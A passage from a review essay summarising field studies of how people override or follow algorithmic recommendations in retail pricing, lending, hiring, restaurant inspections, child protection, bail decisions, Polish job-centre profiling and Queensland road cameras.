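The results suggest letting software screen the managers' overrides and block the lower-ranked half, but neither experiment tested this as a permanent rule. The managers didn't know about the first experiment. Under a permanent rule, they might put less work into overrides they expect the software to reject, as in the model by Athey and colleagues. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount, because managers often cut prices to clear stock, and a coat that keeps its price for two weeks may need a deeper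 cut later in the season.

### Why managers at Zara rejected recommendations

Managers rejected recommendations far more often at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain studied in *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023). During clearance sales, Zara's software recommended a weekly price for each category (similar items sold at the same price), and a manager for each country made the final decision. The software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow its recommendations.

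In the winter sale of 2010, managers overrode the recommendation in 39.0% of decisions in countries where Zara owned the stores and in 53.6% where a franchise partner did, compared with 7% at Zalando. Zalando's rate was probably lower partly because the algorithm's price stayed in place unless a manager changed it, whereas managers at Zara had to confirm or change each price.

Most of Zara's overrides were price cuts. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Managers seem to have kept using their rule from before the software, cutting a price if the stock would not sell out by the end of the sale. They were about one percentage point more likely to override for each extra week a category would take to sell out. Revenue can be highest when some stock remains unsold, but leftover clothes are easier to see than lost revenue.

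The managers' workload also affected overrides, but differently in Zara's own stores and in franchises. For each additional category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely, though the evidence for this is weaker. A heavy workload therefore doesn't always lead to rubber-stamping. Busy people fall back on whatever is easiest, which for some managers was the old rule and for others the software.

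Zara twice changed what managers saw on the screen. In summer 2011, it began to show them the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, as a score between 0 and 100, but this had no clear effect. In summer 2012, it added the manager's own score for the same product group and week of the previous year, so that a manager with a score of 60 could see whether that was better or worse than last year. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, compared with managers of Zara's own stores.

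Zara introduced these changes in every country at the same time and did not randomise them. The managers who had followed the software least moved towards it by 15 percentage points, while those who had followed it most moved away by nearly five. Some of this would have happened without the new screen, because people with unusually high or low figures in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

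Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers overrode the software, but did not measure whether each override earned more or less than the recommended price would have. Revenue performance improved between 2010 and 2013 as managers followed the software more, but other things also changed in those years. The pilot is better evidence that the software's prices were good on average, though some of the overrides could still have been right.

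### Underwriters and software compared directly

The retail studies compare a machine's decisions with and without human changes, while *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares decisions made entirely by software with decisions made by people. In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced software for underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms). It randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter, with equal odds. About two million applications from 4,000 car dealers resulted in 140,000 loans.

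The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit than human-approved loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. In an earlier presentation of the results, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that profitability was 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4% for human-approved loans, and that the default rate was 1.6 points lower.

The software also set interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. A higher rate increases the lender's profit on each loan, but it costs the borrower money and may send some customers to a rival. The profit figures cover only the loans the lender made, so they don't show how much business it lost. They also don't show whether the software treated applicants better, for instance by refusing fewer people who would have repaid.

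Some of the underwriters' poor results came from their incentives. Lenders bid against each other for these loans. A risky borrower who wanted more than 125% of the car's value needed special approval and had to pay a higher rate, so an underwriter who wanted to win the loan had a reason to keep it just under that limit. For loans just under the limit, human underwriters charged less than the software and accepted riskier borrowers. After three years, the default rate on these loans was eight percentage points lower for the software than for the underwriters. A lender might fix part of this by changing how it rewards underwriters, without giving software the authority to decide.

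*Rise of the Machines* found that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the software's performance stayed fairly steady. At this lender, sending the hard cases to people would therefore have given the underwriters the loans on which they did worst relative to the software. The paper measured complexity by how hard it was to predict whether a borrower would default, so the finding may not apply to cases that are hard for another reason, such as a disputed fact that a phone call could settle.

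The experiment had no group in which underwriters reviewed the software's recommendations. It is therefore evidence that the software does better than a person working without it, but it did not test whether a reviewer could have improved the automated loans.

### Giving lenders more room to disagree

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether people make better lending decisions when they can easily depart from an AI model. The lenders were 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. All used a credit-information service whose model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half of the lenders, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the limit and were told to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's score and limit.

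The experiment compared lenders who could easily record a disagreement with lenders who could not. Departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more among lenders with the slider than in the other group. Both groups still decided for themselves how much credit to give, so the experiment did not compare human authority with AI authority.

Their customers' later payments and credit scores also improved more. But Costello and colleagues found that lenders with the slider did better than those without it only when the customer was a private company with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. A small firm's social media accounts were apparently enough to remove the human advantage. The service's model drew on many kinds of data, so a supplier who knew a customer well had little to add once information about the customer was online.

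When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but later received more orders. The model only predicted late payment, but a supplier may accept a late payment to win business. An override can therefore look like an error when judged by late payment alone and still benefit the company, although managers could also use this argument to excuse bad lending.

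Encouraging people to question an AI system may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The encouragement may have worked because it made the officers examine the applications, and not just disagree more often. The laboratory results had suggested that general suspicion could add errors.

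Human involvement sometimes changes what customers do with the result. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice in which a human adviser had the final say over the AI's output. The adviser's changes did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when an adviser was involved, especially for riskier investments, and earned more as a result. A comparison of advice quality alone would have shown little reason to pay the adviser. However, human involvement would do harm if it made customers trust bad advice.

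### Hiring tests and AI interviewers

Hiring decisions usually have higher stakes than pricing or refund decisions, for both the applicant and the employer, and an employer who rejects a good applicant can seldom correct the mistake. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could hire whomever they wanted. Workers hired after the companies introduced the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

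The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when choosing from similar applicants. If managers had mainly used private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. The researchers also found no sign in the output data that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

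The companies introduced the test at different times and did not randomly choose which managers could overrule it. Managers who often overruled the test may have differed in other ways, for example by running workplaces that people were more eager to leave. The evidence therefore supports the same conclusion as the car-parts experiment but is weaker, and it does not show that overruling the test was always a mistake.

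More recent trials instead use AI to interview applicants and leave the hiring decision to people. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interview, looked at a standard test and decided whom to hire. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the company automated information gathering but not the decision.

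Among everyone who applied, those interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be employed a month later. Starts and one-month employment rose by almost the same proportion, so people hired after AI interviews were about as likely to stay as other new workers. The recruiters therefore found more suitable people without a visible fall in quality, at least over that month. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would produce worse results. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI.

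Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, but relied more on the standard test when deciding whether to hire them. They may have trusted interviews less when they had not conducted them themselves. The experiment does not show whether the AI would have made better or worse hiring decisions than the recruiters, because the AI never had the authority to decide.

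Ada Aka and colleagues gave the AI more influence in *Better Together* (2025). They randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary CV screening or a process that began with an AI video interview. Human interviewers then met the applicants who got through, without knowing which route each had taken. They passed 53% of those from the AI route and 29% of the others. Much of this gain may come from interviewing people at all, since a CV gives little evidence of how well someone writes code. A company that already interviews every applicant would probably see a smaller improvement. The human interviewers also never met applicants rejected earlier, so they could not correct wrong rejections.

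### When discretion paid

New products are the clearest case in which people improved on the software, because the car-parts experiment randomly varied who decided. Unusual orders may be another. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Each model learned how that person had priced past orders and applied the same policy consistently, unaffected by whatever had happened that day. In a field experiment, salespeople who saw their own model's price while preparing a quote earned 11% more profit on those quotes than a control group.

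In the same study, a simulation based on past orders suggested that the salespeople would still do better than their models on quotes with unusual or complex features. With the car loans, people did worst on the complex cases. The difference may be that an aluminium salesperson can ask the customer what the order is for and how soon it must arrive, and the answer may determine the price. No similar question would tell an underwriter whether a borrower will lose their job in two years. People may therefore help when a case is hard because it lacks a fact they can find out, and do worse when it is hard because the future is uncertain.

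Local knowledge is useful in the same way. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, gives examples from a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. People decided on loans alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has processed every application and loan officers have made the final decision. The officers write comments on matters such as a firm's business prospects, the support its owner can expect from family, and the reasons for a lawsuit or a gap in cash flow. A simple comparison of the three periods would be weak evidence, because the pandemic and changes in the Chinese economy also affected who repaid.

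Older credit models could not use most of these comments. A current language model can read them, along with emails and letters from customers, so an officer who only passes on written information has less to add than in the earlier studies. An officer who visits the business and asks about the lawsuit still produces information that no model had. The studies of Zara, the car lender and the hiring tests all concern systems that predict one number or grade from structured data, so they can't show how often employees would wrongly overrule a language model that explains its answers and replies to questions. But the managers' uniform discounts, their dislike of leftover stock and the underwriters' wish to win loans did not depend on the kind of software, so they could also affect overrides of newer systems.

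Rare events are harder to study because companies can't schedule an experiment for a crisis, but American car loans during the pandemic offer an indirect comparison. Some lenders mostly let software decide on applicants above a certain credit score and more often use human underwriters just below it. In stable times, the automated loans did better than comparable human-approved loans at the same lender, but after the pandemic began, the human-approved loans did better. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment because government payments and rising used-car prices may have affected borrowers on each side of the threshold differently. If the reversal is real, keeping underwriters in case of a shock is a kind of insurance. The lender earns less in ordinary years and benefits only if someone notices that conditions have changed before the software has approved too many bad loans.

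## Field studies in public services: inspections, advising, child protection and bail

Public agencies seldom have a single measure, like profit, for judging whether an override was a mistake. An inspector who skips a dirty restaurant may save an hour's drive, and the agency values both clean kitchens and inspectors' time. Researchers therefore must choose which outcome to measure, such as violations found, degrees completed, children's injuries or rearrests, and their choice affects how good the reviewers look. The tools in these studies are scores and rankings built mainly from past records, and in each study people made the final decision.

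### Inspectors who kept to their own lists

Choosing which restaurant to inspect next is a moderate-stakes decision, and an inspector can usually reverse it by visiting the skipped restaurant the following week. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department. A 2022 draft of the study with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes the pilot in detail. The inspectors had to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them, so it mattered which ones they chose.

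For four two-week periods in early 2016, the city gave each inspector a list that combined three rankings. The first was the inspector's own planned order of visits. The second came from a simple algorithm that ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The third came from a machine-learning model trained on past inspections and on data from the review site Yelp. The city took restaurants from the top of each ranking, shuffled them and asked inspectors to work down the list. The city told them that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention an algorithm.

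The city scored each violation at one, two or five points according to its severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points, compared with 11.8 for those that only the machine-learning model ranked that highly and 11.7 for those that only a plain average of past results did. The difference is roughly equivalent to one extra five-point violation per restaurant. The two algorithms did about equally well, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

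Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, but 27% of the richer algorithm's own picks and 29% of the simple algorithm's. Nearly all the inspectors favoured their own choices, so a few stubborn individuals can't explain the result.

Inspectors made 228 visits to restaurants that appeared in the top 20 of only one ranking, and found about 8.0 points per visit. By a rough calculation, if they had used those visits for all 205 of the algorithms' picks and 23 of their own, they would have found about 11.3 points per visit, or 40% more. This assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited from the same ranking.

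Nobody inspected the skipped restaurants, so the assumption may be wrong. If inspectors correctly guessed that some of the algorithms' picks were clean, following the list would have gained less. The city had also asked inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, not by the violations they expected to find, so the comparison may understate how well inspectors could predict violations.

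The inspectors' most common explanation was that the algorithms ignored distance, but an unvisited restaurant from the algorithms' rankings was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also checked whether inspectors had chosen restaurants with more serious violations, more customers or a longer time since the last inspection, and found no clear improvement on any of these measures. The inspectors' picks had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 153 and 165 for the algorithms' picks, a difference that could be due to chance.

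Old rules of thumb are a more likely explanation. Inspectors believed that older businesses, chains, seafood restaurants and cheaper places had more violations. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the richer algorithm's picks and 3.2 years for the simpler algorithm's. Glaeser and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The pattern resembles the behaviour of Zara's managers, who kept cutting prices by the rule they had used before the software arrived.

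Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments and found that all of them, including those that had tried using data, gave inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit. The draft, based on the first 29 departments, reports that more than 70% rated this discretion very important. One manager explained that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more inspections as the season approaches, which software might miss. However, a city could add the baseball calendar to its data.

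In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them, and only four used them weekly. Two departments valued discretion because it gives inspectors flexibility and helps prevent burnout, so a city that removed that discretion to find more violations might lose staff. The pilot city kept experimenting with data for a few years, then returned to a system based on required visits and complaints.

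### What college advisers learned from students

A college can use a risk score to identify students who may drop out, but someone still has to decide how to help them. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied how advisers at Georgia State University made that choice. The stakes are usually moderate because a student can ignore poor advice or change a course plan, although following bad advice for years could keep a student from earning a degree.

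The university took part in a randomised trial of a programme that combined an early-warning system, regular reviews of students' degree plans and prompt help from specially trained advisers. Of 1,037 students, 520 entered the programme and 517 received ordinary advising. After four years, students in the programme had earned six more credits on average, and their grade averages were 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

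Students who received the alerts also received more intensive advising, so the trial can't show how much of these gains came from the tool and how much from the advisers. The programme ran at eleven institutions, and only Georgia State had significant gains.

The advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and logged what they did in each from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a course schedule or suggesting career counselling. In written comments, they mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances, career goals and how engaged a student seemed. An algorithm using only administrative records would have lacked much of this information.

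To test whether advisers acted on such knowledge, Schechtman and colleagues compared students with similar records. Suppose two students have the same grades, test scores and family finances, but an adviser suggests career counselling to only one of them. If students who receive this suggestion later do systematically better or worse than similar students who don't, the likely explanation is either that the suggestion affected their results or that advisers chose them for a reason that is missing from the records and also affects results.

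Five of the 20 interventions listed passed this test, more than would usually pass by chance. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three interventions were plausibly based on information not in the records.

They also prove that passing the test does not establish expertise, and that no amount of data from ordinary advising could show whether advisers have it. Suppose an adviser sends every student who mentions a debt to the financial aid office. Students with debts may drop out more often, so the referrals would be correlated with dropping out even if the office helped nobody. The study is therefore good evidence that advisers used private information, but not that students benefited from it. A college could test whether students benefit by randomly varying whether advisers choose the intervention themselves or follow a plan based only on the records.

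### A child-protection trial

The stakes in child protection are far higher than in a refund dispute. Social workers who wrongly dismiss a report may leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family. But *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) has an unusually strong design. It reports a randomised trial with about 170 professionals doing their normal work, and its main measure of harm came from hospital records from outside the agency.

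In the Colorado county where the trial took place, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The algorithm calculated the score mostly from the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up. The algorithm did not use the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

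The trial covered 4,681 children. Children whose families were in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child, from an average of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. An index of six kinds of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which meets the 5% standard. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds before the analysis, but not the method of combining them. Other methods also suggested less harm, though the evidence was somewhat weaker in one case.

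Teams with the score seem to have become better at deciding which reports to investigate. They did not investigate more families, or even more children with high scores. The children they left uninvestigated later suffered less harm than those left uninvestigated by teams without the score. They found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, compared with 6% for teams without the score.

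When the score was available, teams more often mentioned custody, siblings and changes in the family's situation in the discussion notes. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those with long discussions or notes expressing uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

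The tool would have appeared to make no difference if judged by how closely these teams followed its score. Investigation rates were nearly the same for high and low scores, with or without the tool. One reason is that a high score indicates risk but not whether an investigation would help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

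### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

State law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, so the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in such a group from the children whose teams did not have the score. They ranked these children by risk and assumed the agency had investigated the top 30%, about the share the teams actually investigated.

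| What the team did | What the algorithm would do | Assumed harm under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Did not investigate | Not investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Investigated | Not investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Did not investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred, minus a benefit R |

When the team and the algorithm agree, the hospital records give the answer directly. The third row assumes that cancelling the team's investigation would not have increased the harm, but it would have if the investigation protected a child. The estimate is therefore a best case for the algorithm.

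The fourth row depends on how much an investigation would have reduced harm, which nobody knows, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for this reduction, R. They assumed the same reduction for each child, except that harm could not fall below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits. For example, if a child's harm was 0.8 standard deviations above average and R was 0.5, it would fall to 0.3. For comparison, children in foster care and other children differed on this index by about 0.5.

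When R was below one standard deviation, teams with the score did better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For larger values of R, the two did about equally well. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the algorithm probably outperformed automation, but the evidence more safely supports the weaker claim that handing the decision to this algorithm would have brought no clear gain.

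The comparison also depends on how little information the algorithm used. Its score left out the allegation itself, so a child with no previous record could get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A system that could read the allegation would be a stronger alternative to human judgment, but the trial did not test one. Grimon and Mills suggest that withholding some information from the algorithm may even have helped, by reminding workers that their own judgment was necessary. That design could be sensible only if workers still make the decision.

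The researchers also examined whether the agency should have required an investigation for every child with a very high score. Without the tool, uninvestigated children with the maximum score of 20 went on to have harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a requirement might have protected some of them. With the tool, their harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. The teams had apparently found many of the endangered children without a requirement, and imposing one would have added investigations for little further benefit.

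Choosing families purely by score would also have directed more investigations at Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, without a visibly greater reduction in harm for those children.

### Judges who see a risk score

Bail decisions are also high-stakes, because a judge can mistakenly keep someone in jail or release someone who commits another crime. Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on these tools. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a random person who does neither. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. The pretrial tools in one earlier review scored 64% to 73%, so they are informative but still make many errors for a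 judge to correct.

In a randomised trial that Imai and colleagues published in 2023, a judge saw a risk score for some defendants and not for others. Overall, the score had little effect on the judge's decisions. Only one judge took part, so the trial can't show how others would respond, but its result is consistent with the wider literature. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. They also point out that a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve decisions if judges disregard it.

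In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have done, while a minority did better. Grimon and Mills cite this research both as evidence of questionable overrides and as evidence that experts with extra information about a case can improve on an algorithm.

This split matters for policy because a court that judged overrides only by their average result would take discretion away from the judges who use it well. But those judges are hard to identify. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court, so researchers must estimate part of each judge's error rate. A single judge may also make too few overrides for a court to distinguish skill from luck.

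### Following advice to avoid blame

A recommendation can affect a decision even when it contains no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a change in Kentucky to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of risk predictions. Until June 2011, the state's judges saw a defendant's predicted risk but received no advice. After that, the predictions stayed the same, but judges also received a recommendation not to require money bail (a sum the defendant has to post to leave jail) if the risk was low or moderate.

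The algorithm's recommendations led judges to waive money bail more often in low- and moderate-risk cases, by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%. Albright estimated this by comparing these cases with high-risk ones, which received no such recommendation. Comparing cases just above and just below the risk cut-off also gave an increase of about 50%. The recommendations should have had no effect if judges had used the algorithm only for information.

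Albright suggests that the recommendations meant some mistakes did less damage to a judge's reputation. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the error. A judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with the legislators who introduced it, while a judge who went against one bears more of the blame alone. The results fit this explanation, but Albright infers the motive from the judges' decisions and does not measure blame directly. Judges might also have followed the recommendations because they saw them as official policy, or because doing so took less thought.

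Judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendations less often than judges elsewhere, and the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score grew. Albright suggests that the recommendations may have offered judges less political protection in those areas.

Fear of blame can improve decisions or make them worse. Kentucky's recommendations may have offset judges' tendency to set bail just to be safe, since the public sees a rearrest but not an unnecessary detention. The same fear would lead a refund clerk to approve the system's wrong refusal if the manager questions only clerks who disagree with the system. An organisation that wants useful overrides therefore has to avoid punishing people for reasonable overrides that turn out badly.

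### Why reviewers helped in some places and not others

Reviewers seem to have done best when they received new information just before deciding. College advisers talked to the student, and child-protection teams heard the latest allegation. Restaurant inspectors had to choose which restaurants to visit before seeing their kitchens, and much of what they knew came from earlier inspections that the algorithms also used. The services and tools also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

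Judgments of the inspectors also depend on which goal researchers measure. The inspectors wasted many of their visits if the goal was to find violations. But restaurants with good records might become careless if they knew that inspectors would concentrate on those with bad records, and a count of violations would not reveal this at first. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that a department may want inspections to deter violations as well as find them. Their results show that inspectors did worse on the department's main stated goal and no better on several others, which is a stronger criticism than a low score on one measure.

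In child protection, the algorithm predicted foster care, but the main outcome was harm recorded by hospitals. Workers therefore had a chance to contribute their own judgment, because the score did not measure which investigation would help most. If the researchers had compared how well the algorithm and the workers predicted foster care, the algorithm might have looked better relative to the workers.

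Reviewers also differed in how exposed they were to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's name is on the release, while the inspectors in the pilot faced no obvious public blame for skipping a restaurant on a list. Child-protection workers discussed each case as a team until they all agreed, so no single worker had to defend departing from the score. That may have made it easier to treat the score as information rather than an instruction, although the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

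### Why a short trial can mislead

People's use of a tool can change as they gain experience with it. They may start to accept its recommendations without checking, become tired of its warnings, or learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with this problem. They propose measuring four effects separately:

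- The immediate effect is the change when someone receives the tool for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has used it all along and someone receiving it for the first time.
- The global effect is the difference between always having had the tool and never having had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect is the difference between a person who has just lost the tool after long use and a person who never had it.

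In an invented example, clerks decide 70% of cases correctly before they have a tool and 78% when they first receive it. After a year of regular use, they get 73% right with the tool and 65% right without it, because they have fallen out of the habit of investigating. The immediate effect is a gain of eight percentage points (70% to 78%), the habituation effect is a loss of five (78% to 73%), and the global effect is a gain of three (70% to 73%). The skilling effect is a loss of five points (70% to 65%).

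A trial in which the same clerks have the tool for some cases and not for others can miss this decline. At the end of the year it would compare 73% with 65% and again find a gain of eight points, but part of that gain would exist only because the clerks had become worse at working without the tool. The trial can also underestimate how much the tool helped, if clerks learn from it and make better decisions in the cases without it.

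In both the bail trial and the child-protection trial, the same judge or workers made decisions with and without a score. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no evidence that they did, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect an effect. In the child-protection trial, harm fell by similar amounts among children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample. There was no apparent effect in the last quarter, but those children had less time to appear in hospital records. Grimon and Mills therefore can't rule out that workers changed during the 17-month trial, and they could not measure what happened after it ended.

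The inspection pilot lasted only about eight weeks. In a longer trial, inspectors might have followed the algorithms more often after finding that the algorithms' picks had more violations, or less often as the novelty wore off. Other departments reported low usage, which makes a decline plausible, but they used different tools and did not run a comparable trial.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning people to different schedules. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others either start or stop using it at different times. Researchers can then compare new users with experienced ones, and people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. In simulations, this design avoided the bias caused by switching the tool on and off for the same person, but its estimates were less precise. The simulations relied on assumed behaviour and a tool that never changed, so they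 don't show how much real trials have erred. Precision would be a serious problem for a single city, since the department in the pilot had only about 20 to 30 inspectors to divide among the schedules.

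## Records of deployed systems: how often reviewers change the result

Operating records cover months or years of ordinary work, which few trials do, but they usually have no comparison group and seldom include the correct decision for each case. Most report only how often reviewers override the system, and an override rate of 1% could result from either an accurate system or inattentive reviewers.

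Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers override 100. Even if every override corrects an error, reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, and 400 remain. If 60 overrides correct an error and 40 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, reviewers catch 12% of the original errors, and the final decisions contain 480 errors, including the 40 that reviewers introduced.

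In general, the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If the same system had made only 100 errors, 100 overrides could have corrected all of them. Interpreting an override rate therefore requires an estimate of the system's error rate that doesn't come from the same reviewers. Public records on systems in Poland, Queensland and Michigan, and at the American insurer Cigna, each provide part of the information required for this calculation. These systems are simpler than current language models.

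### Unemployed people in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles by "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that about a third of people fell into the third profile, which shut them out of most job-support programmes. They could not appeal against the profile. Being shut out could be more than a moderate loss for someone who needed retraining to find work.

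The software calculated the profile from 24 answers. Eight, such as age and education, came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the profile or change it. According to the labour ministry, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, which means that many knew how to change a profile but rarely did.

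Counsellors could have caught at least half of the wrong profiles only if the software was wrong in no more than about 1.2% of cases. That would be remarkable accuracy for a questionnaire that offered 22 reasons why a person might struggle to find work but left out homelessness and a criminal record.

Nobody can calculate the actual catch rate, because "employment potential" has no right answer to check the profiles against. The ministry could have checked how many people in each profile later found work, but that would have depended partly on the help the profile gave them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. This is independent criticism of the software, but it does not show which profiles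 the counsellors should have changed.

The working conditions make it doubtful that counsellors examined each profile. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. To change a profile, the counsellor had to write a justification and saw a warning that the system recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision.

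The 0.58% figure also understates counsellors' influence, because they shaped the profile before the software calculated it. They asked open questions and matched each reply to a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. When someone was homeless, for example, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers would object to the missing address, or poor job-search and self-presentation skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. A counsellor could therefore steer the result by choosing different answers, without an override appearing in the log.

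This influence did not necessarily make the profiles more accurate. The counsellor who checked the result had also supplied two-thirds of the answers behind it, and some of those were guesses. A counsellor who had wrongly assumed that someone didn't want to work would probably see nothing wrong with a profile based on that assumption.

The Polish government decided to scrap the system by December 2019. Poland's Constitutional Court had ruled against the system in 2018, finding that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data it could use. The ruling did not depend on how often the profiles were wrong or whether counsellors had checked them properly.

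### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Queensland

In Queensland, Australia, reviewers reject most of the images an AI system flags. Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and image-recognition software looks for drivers using a phone or people not wearing a seatbelt properly. Staff at the company that runs the cameras check each flagged image. If they agree with the flag, they send the image to the state's revenue office, where two people review it before the office issues a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

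| Stage | Number | Share that went on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Flagged assessments checked by company staff | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

Assessments outnumber vehicles because the software can check the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt.

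About 4% of the flagged assessments in Queensland led to a fine, so reviewers rejected about 96% of them. At the Polish job centres, people changed fewer than one result in 100. This difference doesn't mean that the Queensland software was worse, because it is meant to filter out images that are unlikely to show an offence, and people didn't have to look at 98.7% of the images. If the department made the software flag fewer images, reviewers would reject a smaller share, but the cameras might miss more offences.

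Reviewers at the camera company also have less reason to trust a flag. If 95 of the last 100 were not worth passing on, a reviewer who approves the next one without checking will usually be wrong. The revenue office's staff, by contrast, agree with about five in six of the cases they receive, so they might start to assume that the company has already checked them properly. They still stopped about 23,000 potential offences in the year.

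The company's staff see images cropped to hide people's identities and details unrelated to the possible offence. Cropping protects privacy and removes some grounds for prejudice, but it could also remove context that would explain what a passenger was doing. The audit report doesn't include how long staff spent on each image, but they had to review about 7,400 flagged assessments a day on average, so the company needed either many reviewers or quick reviews.

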